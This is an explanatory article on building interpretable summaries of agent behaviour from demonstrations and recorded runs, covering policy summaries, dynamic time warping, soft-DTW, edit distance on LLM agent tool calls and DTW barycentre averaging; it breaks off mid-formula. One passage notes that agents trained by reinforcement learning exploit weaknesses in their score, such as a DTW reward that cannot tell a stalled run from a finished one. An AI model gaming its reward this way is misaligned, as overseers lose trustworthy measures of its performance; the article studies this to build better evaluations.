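# Interpretable summaries of learned agent behaviour built from demonstrations and recorded runs

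## What a behaviour summary is and what it is built from

A behaviour summary is a short account of what an agent tends to do across many situations. The agent may be a robot arm, a program that plays video games or software that recommends medical treatments. It has learned how to act, and what it learned is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, where people can't read it directly. People can record the agent at work a thousand times, but nobody will watch all the recordings. Researchers have therefore developed methods that reduce them to something a person can inspect, such as a typical run, a few well-chosen clips, a diagram of the usual steps or a paragraph of text.

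Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, posed summarising an agent's behaviour as a research problem in its own right. The summaries are meant for people who must choose between rival agents, work alongside one, or decide how much to let it do unsupervised. A complete description is no use to these people, because an agent can meet far more situations than anyone could list. Amir et al. point out that even an experienced driver may never have considered a tyre exploding on the car in front.

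### States, actions and runs

An invented example makes the definitions easier to follow. In five recorded runs, a robot arm at a kitchen counter opens a drawer, grasps a cup, places it in the drawer and closes the drawer. The arm works at a different pace in each run, and in one run it carries the cup behind a jug instead of in front of it. The times below are in seconds from the start of each run.

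| Run | Drawer open | Cup grasped | Cup placed | Drawer closed | Route past the jug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 | in front |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 14 | in front |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 | in front |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 20 | in front |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 18 | behind |

The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints, the opening of the gripper, and the positions of the cup and drawer. When the sensors capture only part of the state, papers call what they capture an *observation*. An *action* is what the agent does next, in this case a command to the joints. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same state, from stochastic ones, which give each action a probability. A *run*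 is one recorded execution from start to end, a sequence of states and actions; papers also call it a trajectory, trace, episode or rollout. At ten time steps a second, the five runs above total 790 steps. If each step holds seven joint angles and the gripper opening, that is 6,320 numbers, not counting camera images.

Policies come about in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning* the agent tries things out and receives a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that the total reward over a run (the *return*) goes up. One quantity from this field turns up again and again in work on summaries. The *Q-value* of an action is the return to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

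Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s with action a

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the arm earns a reward of 1 when the drawer closes on the cup and nothing otherwise, and set γ to 1. Then the Q-value is just the chance that the run succeeds. With the cup held over the edge of the counter, carrying on might have a Q-value of 0.95 and opening the gripper one of 0.05. With the arm moving through empty air, a little to the left and a little to the right might both stand at 0.95. The gap between the best and worst action marks the moments at which the choice matters, and HIGHLIGHTS, a well-known method for picking clips, relies on that gap.

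A recording by itself contains no Q-values. These come from the agent's training or from a separate estimate, so a method that needs them cannot be applied directly to recordings of a human teacher.

The other way to get a policy is *imitation learning*, in which the agent learns from *demonstrations*, recorded runs that show how to do the task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrated actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as ordinary regression, which fits a model to the demonstrations so that its predicted actions lie close to the recorded ones, for instance by minimising mean squared error. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from the demonstrations a reward that would account for them. Developers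 often combine imitation with trial and error. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go, started from human games and then improved by reinforcement learning.

### Two meanings of "demonstration"

"Demonstration" has a second meaning, in which the agent shows its behaviour to a person. *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2024) lists "demonstration of its policy", in this sense, as one of three main ways to explain an agent to people. "Clip" is a less confusing word for this kind of demonstration.

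Both kinds can occur in one system. *InterPReT* (2026) is a tool that lets people without technical training teach an agent by demonstration. It then gives them an English summary of the policy's structure and lets them pick a starting position and watch what the agent does from there. The summary covers which features the policy considers, how they connect, and some constants, but users have to watch the runs to see how the agent behaves.

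The two meanings are related because a person watching clips has to generalise from them, much as a learning algorithm generalises from demonstrations. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) uses this similarity to choose clips, by giving candidate sets to an imitation learner and keeping the set from which it best reconstructs the policy. But nobody knows how people generalise. A viewer might infer the agent's goal and predict from that, or might just match new situations to ones in the clips. In earlier experiments by the same group, clips chosen for one kind of learner often worked badly for another.

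### Demonstrator, policy and recorded runs

A summary can describe the demonstrator, the trained policy, or the particular runs that were recorded. These differ in behaviour more often than one would expect, so a summary that is accurate about one can be wrong about another.

Some behaviour summaries describe the demonstrator rather than a trained agent such as a robot or game player. *Explaining by Imitating* (2023) fits a readable policy to recorded decisions to model how the decision-maker reached them, possibly from biased beliefs. But most readers of a behaviour summary want to know about the trained policy, and demonstrations are unreliable evidence about it.

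A learner's behaviour can differ from the demonstrations because its body differs from the demonstrator's. Osa and colleagues note that a motion a human performs easily may be impossible for a humanoid robot, which then has to do something else. Demonstrations also never cover every situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how errors compound. A small error takes the learner slightly off the expert's path, where its predictions are worse, which takes it further off, so the two can end far apart even from the same starting state. Finally, when demonstrators do a thing in two ways and the model can represent only one, the usual fitting method produces a compromise between them. If half the demonstrations go in front of the jug and half go behind it, the learned arm could go straight at the jug.

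A policy can also match every demonstration for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the problem, and Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) give an example in *CIVIL*. A person teaches a robot arm to fetch a coffee cup in a kitchen where a bowl always stands beside the cup. The robot may learn to go to the spot beside the bowl. When Dai and colleagues applied existing imitation methods to this task, they found that the robot could fixate on the bowl and then be unable to make coffee once the bowl was removed. The summary "reaches for the cup" would be false of such a robot, even though it correctly describes the teacher. Exposing the mistake requires moving the bowl, because more recordings of the same arrangement would not reveal it.

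An agent can also outperform the demonstrators it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. A summary of those players would understate the model's ability.

A policy's recorded runs may also fail to show its faults. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a music recommender that answers 10% of all requests with the same song, "The Final Countdown". A recording of five independent requests would miss this fault with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Even when a recording does contain a fault, the policy may not be the cause. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) discusses a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The cause could be an outdated position estimate, a poor choice of grasp or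 a late motor response, and the recording would look much the same in each case.

### The summarisation problem

Amir and colleagues put the task formally in 2019. Given a simulator of the agent, choose k pairs of a state and the action that the agent takes in it:

T = { (s₁, a₁), …, (s_k, a_k) }

The number k limits how much the viewer has to look at. Instead of fixing k, one can find the smallest T that meets some guarantee, such as covering the state space. A single moment is hard to interpret, so later work often picks short sequences. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses k clips of l consecutive steps each. Three two-second clips from the kitchen arm would hold 60 of the 790 steps, a bit under 8%.

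Amir and colleagues build a three-part framework around this core and illustrate it with search-and-rescue robots. State representation is how the situation is described to a person. The robot works from raw sensor readings, but its operator would do better with a map and the likelihood of collapse in each area. State extraction is the choice of which moments to show. It could favour moments when a wrong action would have serious consequences, moments that differ from each other, or common ones. For someone choosing between two robots, the useful moments are those in which the robots would act differently. The interface is how the summary reaches the user, who should be able to ask for more. Video suits a physical robot, while charts and text may suit an investment adviser.

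The parts depend on each other. The extraction step has to measure how similar two states are to avoid showing the same thing twice, and that measure depends on the representation. If the representation of the kitchen leaves out the jug, the odd run looks like a somewhat longer version of the others.

It is a position paper and presents its requirements (good coverage, reasonable length, relevance to the user's purpose, and some sense of how likely each situation is) as hypotheses. Saulières still uses its framework to introduce policy summaries in 2026.

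Amir and colleagues use a medical example to contrast such summaries with explanations of single decisions. A *local* explanation gives the agent's reasons for prescribing this drug to this patient, after the fact. A *global* summary shows a range of patients and the treatment each would get, before the agent treats anyone. A local explanation can be correct and still miss a problem in the agent's overall behaviour. For the music recommender, playing that song once is fine, but the fault is how often it does so, which an explanation of one choice won't show.

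Rachum and colleagues think that describing the whole policy is also too broad, since a user may care about one habit among hundreds. They define a behaviour as something that recurs over many runs, comes in degrees and applies only in certain states, and they measure it with a function that turns a policy into a number. They treat policy summaries as a separate task because they want to explain why an agent has a habit. This distinction is reasonable, since a summary can show that the arm usually passes in front of the jug without explaining why. The 2022 work on reward decomposition combines summaries with explanations by attaching reasons for individual choices to the clips.

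### Selecting and composing

The distinction between extractive and abstractive text summaries also applies well to recorded behaviour. *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language* (2022) defines an *extractive* summary as one that selects pieces of the original and an *abstractive* summary as one that consists of new text. For recorded behaviour, extractive summaries include clips, important states and whole runs that represent a group. Abstractive summaries include anything newly computed or written, such as an average path, a graph of typical steps, a logical rule or a paragraph.

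Selected material, such as clips, shows events that actually happened. It can still mislead if those events are unusual, and viewers must work out the general pattern themselves. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) makes this second criticism of clips and uses a language model to describe the pattern in writing. A composed summary can state what an agent usually or never does, but it can also include things that never happened. For example, the average of a route in front of a jug and a route behind it passes through the jug. The paper also warns that a language model may produce a fluent, plausible account of a strategy the agent does not have.

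### Fidelity, coverage and brevity

Admoni and colleagues describe a good summary as a balance of coverage, brevity (which they call parsimony) and fidelity. *Coverage* is how much of the agent's range of behaviour the summary represents, and *fidelity* is how closely the summary agrees with what the agent does. They measure fidelity against the recordings from which they built the summary. A stricter test also includes runs that weren't used to build it, because a summary can fit the original recordings exactly and still fail on new ones.

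The kitchen arm shows how these conflict. The one-line summary "The arm puts the cup in the drawer and closes it" holds for all five runs, so its fidelity is hard to fault. But it leaves out the pace, the grip and the route, and it would fit many other policies equally well, including one that slams the drawer.

Showing one run in full restores the detail. Run 3, the run of middle length, takes fifteen seconds to watch and includes every movement the arm made. But the viewer cannot tell which of those movements are habits. A sensible viewer would wrongly conclude that the arm always passes in front of the jug and always takes about fifteen seconds. Run 5 would be an even worse choice, although every frame of it is real.

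The full record contains everything the sensors caught. Its five runs take only 79 seconds to watch, but a thousand runs of the same average length would take nearly four and a half hours, and the viewer would have to do all the comparing. Even a complete record of five runs doesn't show everything the policy might do. None of them includes a jammed drawer or a missing cup, and one trip behind the jug is too few to tell whether it was a fluke, a reaction to something on the counter or a regular second strategy.

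A better summary than any of these would be something like "The arm opened the drawer before it grasped the cup in all five runs, took 12 to 20 seconds, and passed in front of the jug four times and behind it once." This is one sentence, and it keeps the variation between runs. Extracting it from the raw recordings takes some work, because the same step can happen at different times in different runs. Seven seconds in, the cup is halfway to the drawer in run 1, while the gripper is still empty in run 4.

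## Aligning repeated runs

The same step happens at different times in different runs. If a program subtracts the arm's position in run 1 from its position in run 4 at each tick, it will therefore report large differences even though the arm did the same thing in both runs. Run 1 also ends at twelve seconds, so the program has nothing to subtract from run 4 after that.

Stretching every run to the same length doesn't fix this, because a slow run is rarely slow throughout. The kitchen arm starts its grasp 42% of the way through run 1 but only 33% of the way through run 5, because run 5's extra seconds went into the trip behind the jug. At the 40% mark, the arm is already carrying the cup in run 5 but has not yet grasped it in run 1.

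Human demonstrators vary even more. In *Gaussian-Process-based Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Arduengo, Colomé and colleagues (2020) note that people find it very difficult to repeat a movement at the same velocity. In *Arc-Length-Based Warping for Robot Skill Synthesis from Multiple Demonstrations*, Braglia, Tebaldi and colleagues (2024) recorded people guiding a robot arm by hand along the same path several times, at very different speeds and with stops.

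Alignment matches each step of one run to the corresponding step of another, even when the two steps happen at different times. For example, second 7 of run 1 matches second 12 of run 4 because the cup is halfway to the drawer at both points. Once the runs are aligned, one can average them, find the run that differs from the others, or compare a new run with a model of the task.

### Dynamic time warping

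The standard method is *dynamic time warping* (DTW), which Sakoe and Chiba described in 1978 for speech recognition, where people say the same word at different rates. DTW finds the matching with the smallest total difference between paired steps, subject to a few conditions. It must match the first steps of the two runs to each other, and likewise the last steps. It can never go backwards in either run. Every step must have at least one partner but may have several, so a slow stretch of one run can match a fast stretch of the other.

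*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the condition on order matters. It examines optimal transport, which pairs up frames without regard to order, and gives an example in which an agent that visits all the subgoals in reverse scores the same as one that visits them in the right order.

DTW first needs a cost c(i, j) for pairing step i of one run with step j of the other, for instance the distance between the two gripper positions. It then fills in a table D, where D(i, j) is the lowest total cost of matching the first i steps of one run to the first j steps of the other:

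D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{ D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) }

The table starts with D(0, 0) = 0, and every other entry in row 0 and column 0 is infinite. The three options in the minimum are the three ways to reach the pair (i, j): advancing both runs by one step, only the first, or only the second.

For example, two short runs of a gripper on a rail have positions A = (0, 1, 3, 3) and B = (0, 0, 1, 2), and the distance between a pair of positions is their absolute difference.

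| | B₁ = 0 | B₂ = 0 | B₃ = 1 | B₄ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A₃ = 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A₄ = 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

For example, in the row for A₃ and the column for B₄, the positions differ by 1. The neighbouring entries are 0 (diagonally), 1 (above) and 2 (to the left), so the entry is 1 plus the smallest of these, 1 + 0 = 1. The bottom right corner gives the total difference under the best alignment, which is 2. Comparing the runs tick by tick gives a total of 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

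To recover the matching, we start at the corner and trace back through the entries that supplied each minimum. A₁ goes with both B₁ and B₂, A₂ goes with B₃, and A₃ and A₄ both go with B₄. The late start of run B no longer adds to the total. The remaining 2 comes from a real difference, since B stops one unit short of A. DTW counts that difference twice because A stays at its end point for two ticks. DTW totals therefore grow with the length of the runs, and people often divide them by that length before comparing them.

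For runs of N and M steps the table has N × M entries, so the running time is O(NM). Runs 1 and 4 of the kitchen arm have 120 and 200 steps, so their table has 24,000 entries. A computer can fill that quickly, but comparing every pair among a thousand such runs takes nearly half a million tables. The *Sakoe-Chiba band* reduces the running time to O(NW) by filling in only the entries where i and j differ by at most W. In the small example, a band with W = 1 keeps 10 of the 16 entries and still contains the best path. Braglia and colleagues measured an average of 2.4 seconds for full DTW, 0.82 for the banded version and 0.008 for FastDTW, whose running time grows linearly with length.

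Using a band also assumes that the runs never drift far apart. Run 1 ends at step 120 and run 4 at step 200, so a band narrower than 80 steps would exclude the corner of the table unless one first rescaled the runs to a common length.

### Soft-DTW

The minimum in the recurrence causes trouble when alignment is part of training a neural network. Networks learn through many small adjustments that each lower an error, and this works best when the error changes smoothly. A minimum depends on only one of its inputs at a time and can switch abruptly to another. *Soft-DTW*, which Cuturi and Blondel introduced in 2017, keeps the table but replaces the minimum with a soft minimum:

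softmin(z₁, z₂, z₃) = −γ log( e^(−z₁/γ) + e^(−z₂/γ) + e^(−z₃/γ) )

The *temperature* γ determines how much the larger values contribute to the soft minimum. The three candidate values for the bottom right corner of the table above are 2, 1 and 4. Their ordinary minimum is 1, and their soft minimum is about 0.65 at γ = 1 and 1.00 at γ = 0.1. As γ approaches zero, soft-DTW converges to plain DTW.

In *SURE*, Zhang, Choo and colleagues (2026) use soft-DTW to train a robot policy. They compare the short sequence of movements that the policy predicts with the one in the demonstration, and soft-DTW avoids penalising the policy for being slightly early or late. They start with a high temperature and lower it during training. A soft minimum is lower than the true minimum, so comparing a sequence with itself doesn't give zero. To correct this, they need to subtract half of each sequence's soft-DTW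 value against itself. They also need to add a penalty for ending in a different place from the demonstration, so that the policy still makes progress on the task while the alignment allows local delays.

On simulated manipulation tasks, their policy succeeded 97.0% of the time, against 87.1% for a comparable policy trained for the same number of steps. Their policy also had a new component for producing actions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the alignment contributed. Someone who only wants to inspect recordings doesn't need smoothness and can use plain DTW.

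### What to compare

DTW minimises the cost function it is given, so a poorly chosen one gives a poor alignment. Arduengo and colleagues give the example of a robot that places objects on shelves at different heights. If the cost is the distance between gripper positions, DTW matches a point halfway up to the high shelf with the end of a run to the low shelf, because the two positions are close.

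Their remedy is a *task-completion index*, the share of its total path that the gripper has covered by step k:

ζ(k) = distance travelled up to step k / distance travelled in the whole run

The distance is a weighted combination of how far the gripper moved and how far it turned. The index rises from 0 to 1 in every run, whichever shelf the robot is reaching for. DTW then compares index values instead of positions.

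This works when the runs have similar proportions, but a detour misaligns them. Suppose the kitchen gripper travels 60 centimetres to the cup and 60 more to the drawer, so that the index is 0.5 at the grasp. If the trip behind the jug adds 60 centimetres after the grasp in a second run, the grasp there falls at 0.33. The index then matches the grasp in the first run with a moment in the second when the gripper is already carrying the cup. The index also doesn't advance while the gripper closes.

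Braglia and colleagues go further and remove timing from the runs before comparing them. Their algorithm joins the recorded points with straight lines, then places new points along the path, each a fixed distance Δ from the last. The new path depends on *arc length*, the distance along the curve, rather than on time. An arm that stands still adds no points, so a run with a five-second pause gives the same path as one without it. The twentieth point of one run can then be matched directly with the twentieth point of another. They tested six ways of averaging runs on recordings of handwriting movements. A synchrony score with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.994–0.995 using time to 0.997–0.998 using arc length. The gain is consistent, but the time-based scores were already so close to the maximum that they left little room for improvement.

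Aligning runs by index or arc length doesn't help much when the runs come from different bodies. In *BATCH*, Liu and Song (2026) match videos of people wearing camera glasses to videos of a robot doing the same task. They train a network to turn each frame, together with the frames just before it, into a list of 128 numbers called an *embedding*. Frames from the same stage of the task should get similar embeddings, whether they show a hand or a gripper.

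This training doesn't require stage labels. The method takes a robot frame, finds the closest human frames, then finds the robot frames closest to those. If the embedding is good, this search returns to the original frame. A task can pass through similar states several times, so the method keeps several candidate matches instead of averaging them. It also learns to give little weight to frames that have no counterpart, such as those showing a person doing something irrelevant to the task.

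Liu and Song then run *subsequence DTW* on the embeddings. This variant can match a short robot clip to any stretch of a longer human video.

They tested the matches on two tasks with known phases. One was to move an object in and out of a container in a four-phase cycle that repeats six or seven times, with the human about twice as fast as the robot. In the other, which has three phases, the human put a cup on a saucer 3.4 times as fast. *Phase overlap* is the percentage of matched frames that belong to the same phase. It can't tell the start of a phase from its end, so a second measure gives each frame f a progress value:

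p(f) = (1/K) · ( k + (f − s) / (e − s + 1) )

K is the number of phases, k is the current phase counted from 0, and s and e are the current phase's first and last frames. Halfway through the second of four phases, p is 0.375. The *phase-progress error* is the average difference in p between matched frames. Each table cell shows overlap, then error. "Same" means the human videos came from the robot's own surroundings, and "new" means they came from other scenes.

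| Method | Container, same | Container, new | Cup, same | Cup, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding with DTW | 69.0% / .061 | 57.8% / .098 | 64.8% / .088 | 71.7% / .075 |
| Learned embedding, no warping | 61.8% / .080 | 24.7% / .231 | 61.9% / .092 | 70.8% / .085 |
| General-purpose image features with DTW | 39.4% / .148 | 42.3% / .156 | 48.9% / .294 | 22.1% / .433 |
| Hand and gripper poses with DTW | 17.1% / .264 | 33.8% / .183 | 70.4% / .118 | 67.1% / .123 |
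| Stretching to equal length | 34.9% / .194 | 25.5% / .218 | 32.5% / .217 | 60.4% / .139 |

Warping made a large difference in one column and a modest difference in the other three. Replacing the embedding with general-purpose features hurt the results more than removing warping did in three of the four columns. Poses worked well for the cup but badly for the container, so no single cost function suits every task.

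Even the learned embedding put 28% to 42% of matched frames in different phases. Averaging over such an alignment would mix grasping with carrying. Repeated runs of one robot should be easier to align, since the body and camera stay the same, but this test doesn't measure that. Liu and Song also warn that their method may work poorly when the human and the robot act in a different order.

### Runs made of symbols

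Some runs come as sequences of names to begin with. A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that searches email or one that adds a calendar entry, and its record includes the name of each tool. The usual way to compare two such sequences is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The computation fills in a table much like DTW's:

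E(i, j) = min{ E(i−1, j) + 1, E(i, j−1) + 1, E(i−1, j−1) + m }

where m is 0 if the two symbols are the same and 1 if they differ. The borders count up from zero, because turning an empty sequence into one of length i takes i insertions.

Edit distance differs from DTW mainly in that it counts repeated actions. An agent that calls search, search, search, edit has an edit distance of 2 from an agent that calls search, edit. DTW would match all three searches to the one search, giving a distance of zero. Ignoring repetition is right for an arm moving slowly, but an agent that searches three times may have failed twice.

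Edit distance can exaggerate differences in the order of steps. If the kitchen arm grasps the cup before it opens the drawer, its four-step sequence is 2 edits away from the usual one, even though the order may not matter. A run that replaces two of the steps with completely different ones is also 2 edits away.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) used edit distance to test whether an agent does the same thing when given the same request twice. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

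*Tool-sequence similarity* is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance between two runs to the length of the longer run, averaged over all pairs of runs. *Argument consistency* is the number of settings the agent fills in identically in two calls, divided by the number of distinct settings that appear in either. If two calls create a calendar entry with the same date, time and duration but different titles, the titles count separately, so the calls share three settings out of five and score 0.6. The *divergence point* is the step at which two runs first differ.

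Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87, ranging from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. Argument consistency averaged 0.69. Vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" lowered tool-sequence similarity from 0.89 to 0.79 and argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52. When runs diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps. The agents' closing messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even after identical tool sequences.

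Yagubyan concludes that agents follow a stable procedure and vary the details, but part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from how the two measures work. Edit distance realigns two runs after an extra call, while argument consistency compares calls by position, so one extra call at the start can reduce every later comparison to zero. He lists this among the paper's limitations.

The early divergence is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so the first two steps make up most of a typical run. Runs that last for hours may not diverge so early.

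Consistent tool sequences were associated with success. Combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 produced correct results 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness. Some of the relationship between tool sequences and correctness comes from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if it called all the required tools, so skipping one lowered both consistency and correctness. The paper also claims that a run that departs from a reference sequence is nearly three times as likely to fail, but gives no calculation for single runs. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current ones.

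An agent can also make the same mistake every time and get a perfect consistency score. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, treat consistency and correctness as independent for this reason. Their measure compares what actions mean. A language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another gives each pair of actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The measure adds these scores up over two runs from the same starting point, with later steps counting for less:

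U = E[ d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + … ]

Here γ is the discount from the Q-value, not a temperature. This measure can treat "Alice" and "alice" in a contact search as the same, whereas argument consistency counts them as different. A second network learns to predict U from the conversation so far, so the spread of an agent's runs can be estimated before they happen. When Abichandani and colleagues used this as a training signal, variation in progress between runs fell in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The measure still pairs actions by step number, so one harmless extra call can misalign two runs.

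### Checkpoints instead of steps

Two runs can reach the same result through completely different steps. For example, one agent might find a share price by browsing a website, while another writes a script to download it. Edit distance counts all these steps as differences. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead aligns runs by shared checkpoints, called information nodes. Each checkpoint, such as "extracted the database schema", marks where the system has enough information to move on to its next subgoal, regardless of the steps it took.

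InconLens is a visual tool for systems in which one language-model agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to the others. It extracts candidate checkpoints from the orchestrator's messages, because these state what information the system needs next and omit most low-level noise. The software turns each message into an embedding and splits the sequence wherever two neighbouring messages differ too much. A language model then describes each segment, and the software merges descriptions that are nearly the same. The developer edits the resulting list and decides which checkpoints to use. A flow diagram shows how many runs passed each checkpoint, failed there, or failed and then recovered.

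In a case study, a developer examined five runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system, on the task of rebalancing an investment portfolio. The checkpoints included reading the file of holdings, finding the price of Nvidia shares and getting the exchange rate for the yen. No run finished the task, so a summary of outcomes would have shown five identical failures, but the checkpoints showed that the runs had failed at different places. Some never located the right files. Others searched websites repeatedly without progress, while some partly successful runs got past this stage when the orchestrator switched to a script.

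This result is useful but comes from a small test. The developer had helped design the tool, and she refined the checkpoints using her own knowledge of the task. Someone who chose coarser checkpoints would have seen less. The overview also omits what happens between checkpoints, so Yan and colleagues keep the original logs one click away.

### Where alignment misleads

DTW can match any number of steps in one run to a single step of another. Huey and colleagues describe a case in which this hides a failure, because an agent that gets stuck at the second subgoal receives the same DTW score as one that completes every subgoal.

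For example, a demonstration passes through positions 0, 2 and 4, and each matched pair of steps adds 0 to the total if the positions are the same and 1 if they differ. One agent goes through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and finishes. Positions 1 and 3, which the demonstration skipped, each add 1, so its total is 2. Another agent goes through 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 and stops. Position 1 adds 1, the first two steps at position 2 match the demonstration's 2 and add nothing, and the last step adds 1 because the rules force it to match position 4, so the total is also 2.

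Huey and colleagues also measured what this does to training. They trained simulated robot arms on ten tasks from a single video each, and sped up most of the video by five to ten times. With DTW as the reward, the agents earned on average 0.01 of what the expert earned. The team's own method, ORCA, reached 0.50. It keeps a running score of how well the agent has covered the demonstration in order:

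C(t, j) = max{ C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) · P(t, j) }

P(t, j) is close to 1 when the agent at time t is where the demonstration was at frame j, and close to 0 when it is far from there. Because each frame's score is multiplied by the score of the frame before it, an agent that never reaches position 4 scores close to 0 for the final frame, however long it waits at position 2.

The result of 0.01 overstates the danger for someone who only compares recordings. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for exploiting any weakness in its score, whereas recorded runs were not produced to exploit the alignment. But some runs do stall, and a summary that groups them with successful runs hides the failure its reader most needs to know about. It helps to check the final state separately and to look for any step matched to an unusually large number of steps in the other run.

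A better alignment rule can't make up for a comparison that misses the important detail. Huey and colleagues found that when agents trained with ORCA on slowed-down videos failed, the agents followed the general motion of the demonstration but got details wrong, such as lining up the gripper with the object. The researchers suspect that the image comparison responds mostly to the large, visible arm. With the same comparison, two kitchen runs could look nearly identical even if the gripper closed beside the cup in one of them.

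Finally, alignment removes differences in timing, which are sometimes meaningful. After alignment by position, an arm that slams the drawer looks the same as one that closes it gently, because both pass through the same positions. Alignment also hides an arm's pauses before each grasp, which may come from a problem with its camera. Braglia and colleagues treat timing as a distortion, which is sensible when the aim is to recover the shape of a path that people traced unevenly by hand.

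The timing information is easy to keep. The algorithm of Braglia and colleagues returns the original time of every point on the resampled path, and a DTW matching records how many steps each stage took in each run. In the kitchen example, carrying the cup from the grasp to the drawer took 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9 seconds, and the summary can list these times beside the aligned path.

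## Computing a typical run and its spread

If a gripper closes at second 3 in one run and at second 5 in another, the plain average of the two recordings shows a half-closed gripper for two seconds, which happened in neither run. With an open gripper recorded as 1 and a closed one as 0, the average is 1 until second 3, 0.5 until second 5 and 0 after that. The error is harder to notice with more runs. In its five runs, the kitchen arm grasped the cup at seconds 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9, so its average opening drops to 0.8, then 0.4, 0.2 and 0 over four seconds, which a viewer would take for a slow, careful grip.

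The spread around the average is also misleading. At second 4 the two grippers differ as much as possible, although both runs performed the step in the same way. Braglia and colleagues saw this in recordings of hand-guided robot movements, where the unaligned runs had a high variance around a distorted average path.

Alignment fixes both problems by averaging matched steps instead of steps that occur at the same time. But DTW aligns only two runs at a time, and a summary may have to cover a thousand runs.

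### DTW barycentre averaging

One way to define a typical run is as the sequence x with the smallest average squared DTW distance to the N recorded runs:

F(x) = (1/N) · Σₖ dtw²(x, xₖ)

Here dtw² is the sum of the squared differences between matched steps. According to *Nonsmooth Analysis and Subgradient Methods* (2017), no known polynomial-time algorithm finds the best x. Aligning all the runs at once takes about Lᴺ operations for N runs of L steps. For 45 runs of 100 steps, that is more operations than there are particles in the universe (*Dynamic Time Warping averaging of time series*, 2016).

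The usual approximation is *DTW barycentre averaging* (DBA), from Petitjean, Ketterlin and Gançarski (2011), in *A global averaging method for dynamic time warping, with applications to clustering*. It works as follows:

1. Pick a starting run as the current average.
2. Align every recorded run to the current average with DTW.
3. Replace each step of the average with the mean of all the recorded steps matched to it.
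4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average stops changing.

The two short gripper runs from the DTW example, A = (0, 1, 3, 3) and B = (0, 0, 1, 2), illustrate this. The algorithm starts from A. Both zeros of B match A's first step, B's 1 matches A's 1, and B's final 2 matches both of A's 3s. Averaging the values matched to each step gives (0, 1, 2.5, 2.5). Realigning the runs to this average gives the same matches, so the algorithm stops, with F = 0.5.

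Starting from B gives a different answer. Both of A's 3s now match B's final 2, so the last step becomes (2 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 2.67. The result is (0, 0, 1, 2.67), with F = 0.33. The average keeps B's slow start, and its end is closer to A's because A waited there for two ticks. The first answer was worse, and the algorithm could not move from it to a better one, so the choice of starting run affects the quality of the typical run as well as its timing.

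The Python routine *petitjean barycenter average*, from aeon, can start from the plain mean, a random choice or a *medoid*, the recorded run closest to all the others. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the R language, the order of the remaining runs doesn't matter once the start is fixed. It therefore makes sense to try several starts and keep the result with the lowest F.

DBA's output has the same format as a recording, so a viewer can replay it. It doesn't include a measure of spread, but the matched steps can be used to calculate one. In the version that started from A, the third step is the mean of 3 and 2, so a summary can report the range 2 to 3 beside it.

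### Estimating a hidden run

Averaging positions can also produce a motion that the machine can't perform. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, ran into this with a remote-controlled helicopter that an expert pilot flew through aerobatic manoeuvres. The average of several flips may violate the physics of flight. They therefore assumed that the pilot was attempting one ideal flight each time, and treated each demonstration as a noisy, time-warped observation of it:

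zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + noise

yⱼ = z_τ(j) + noise

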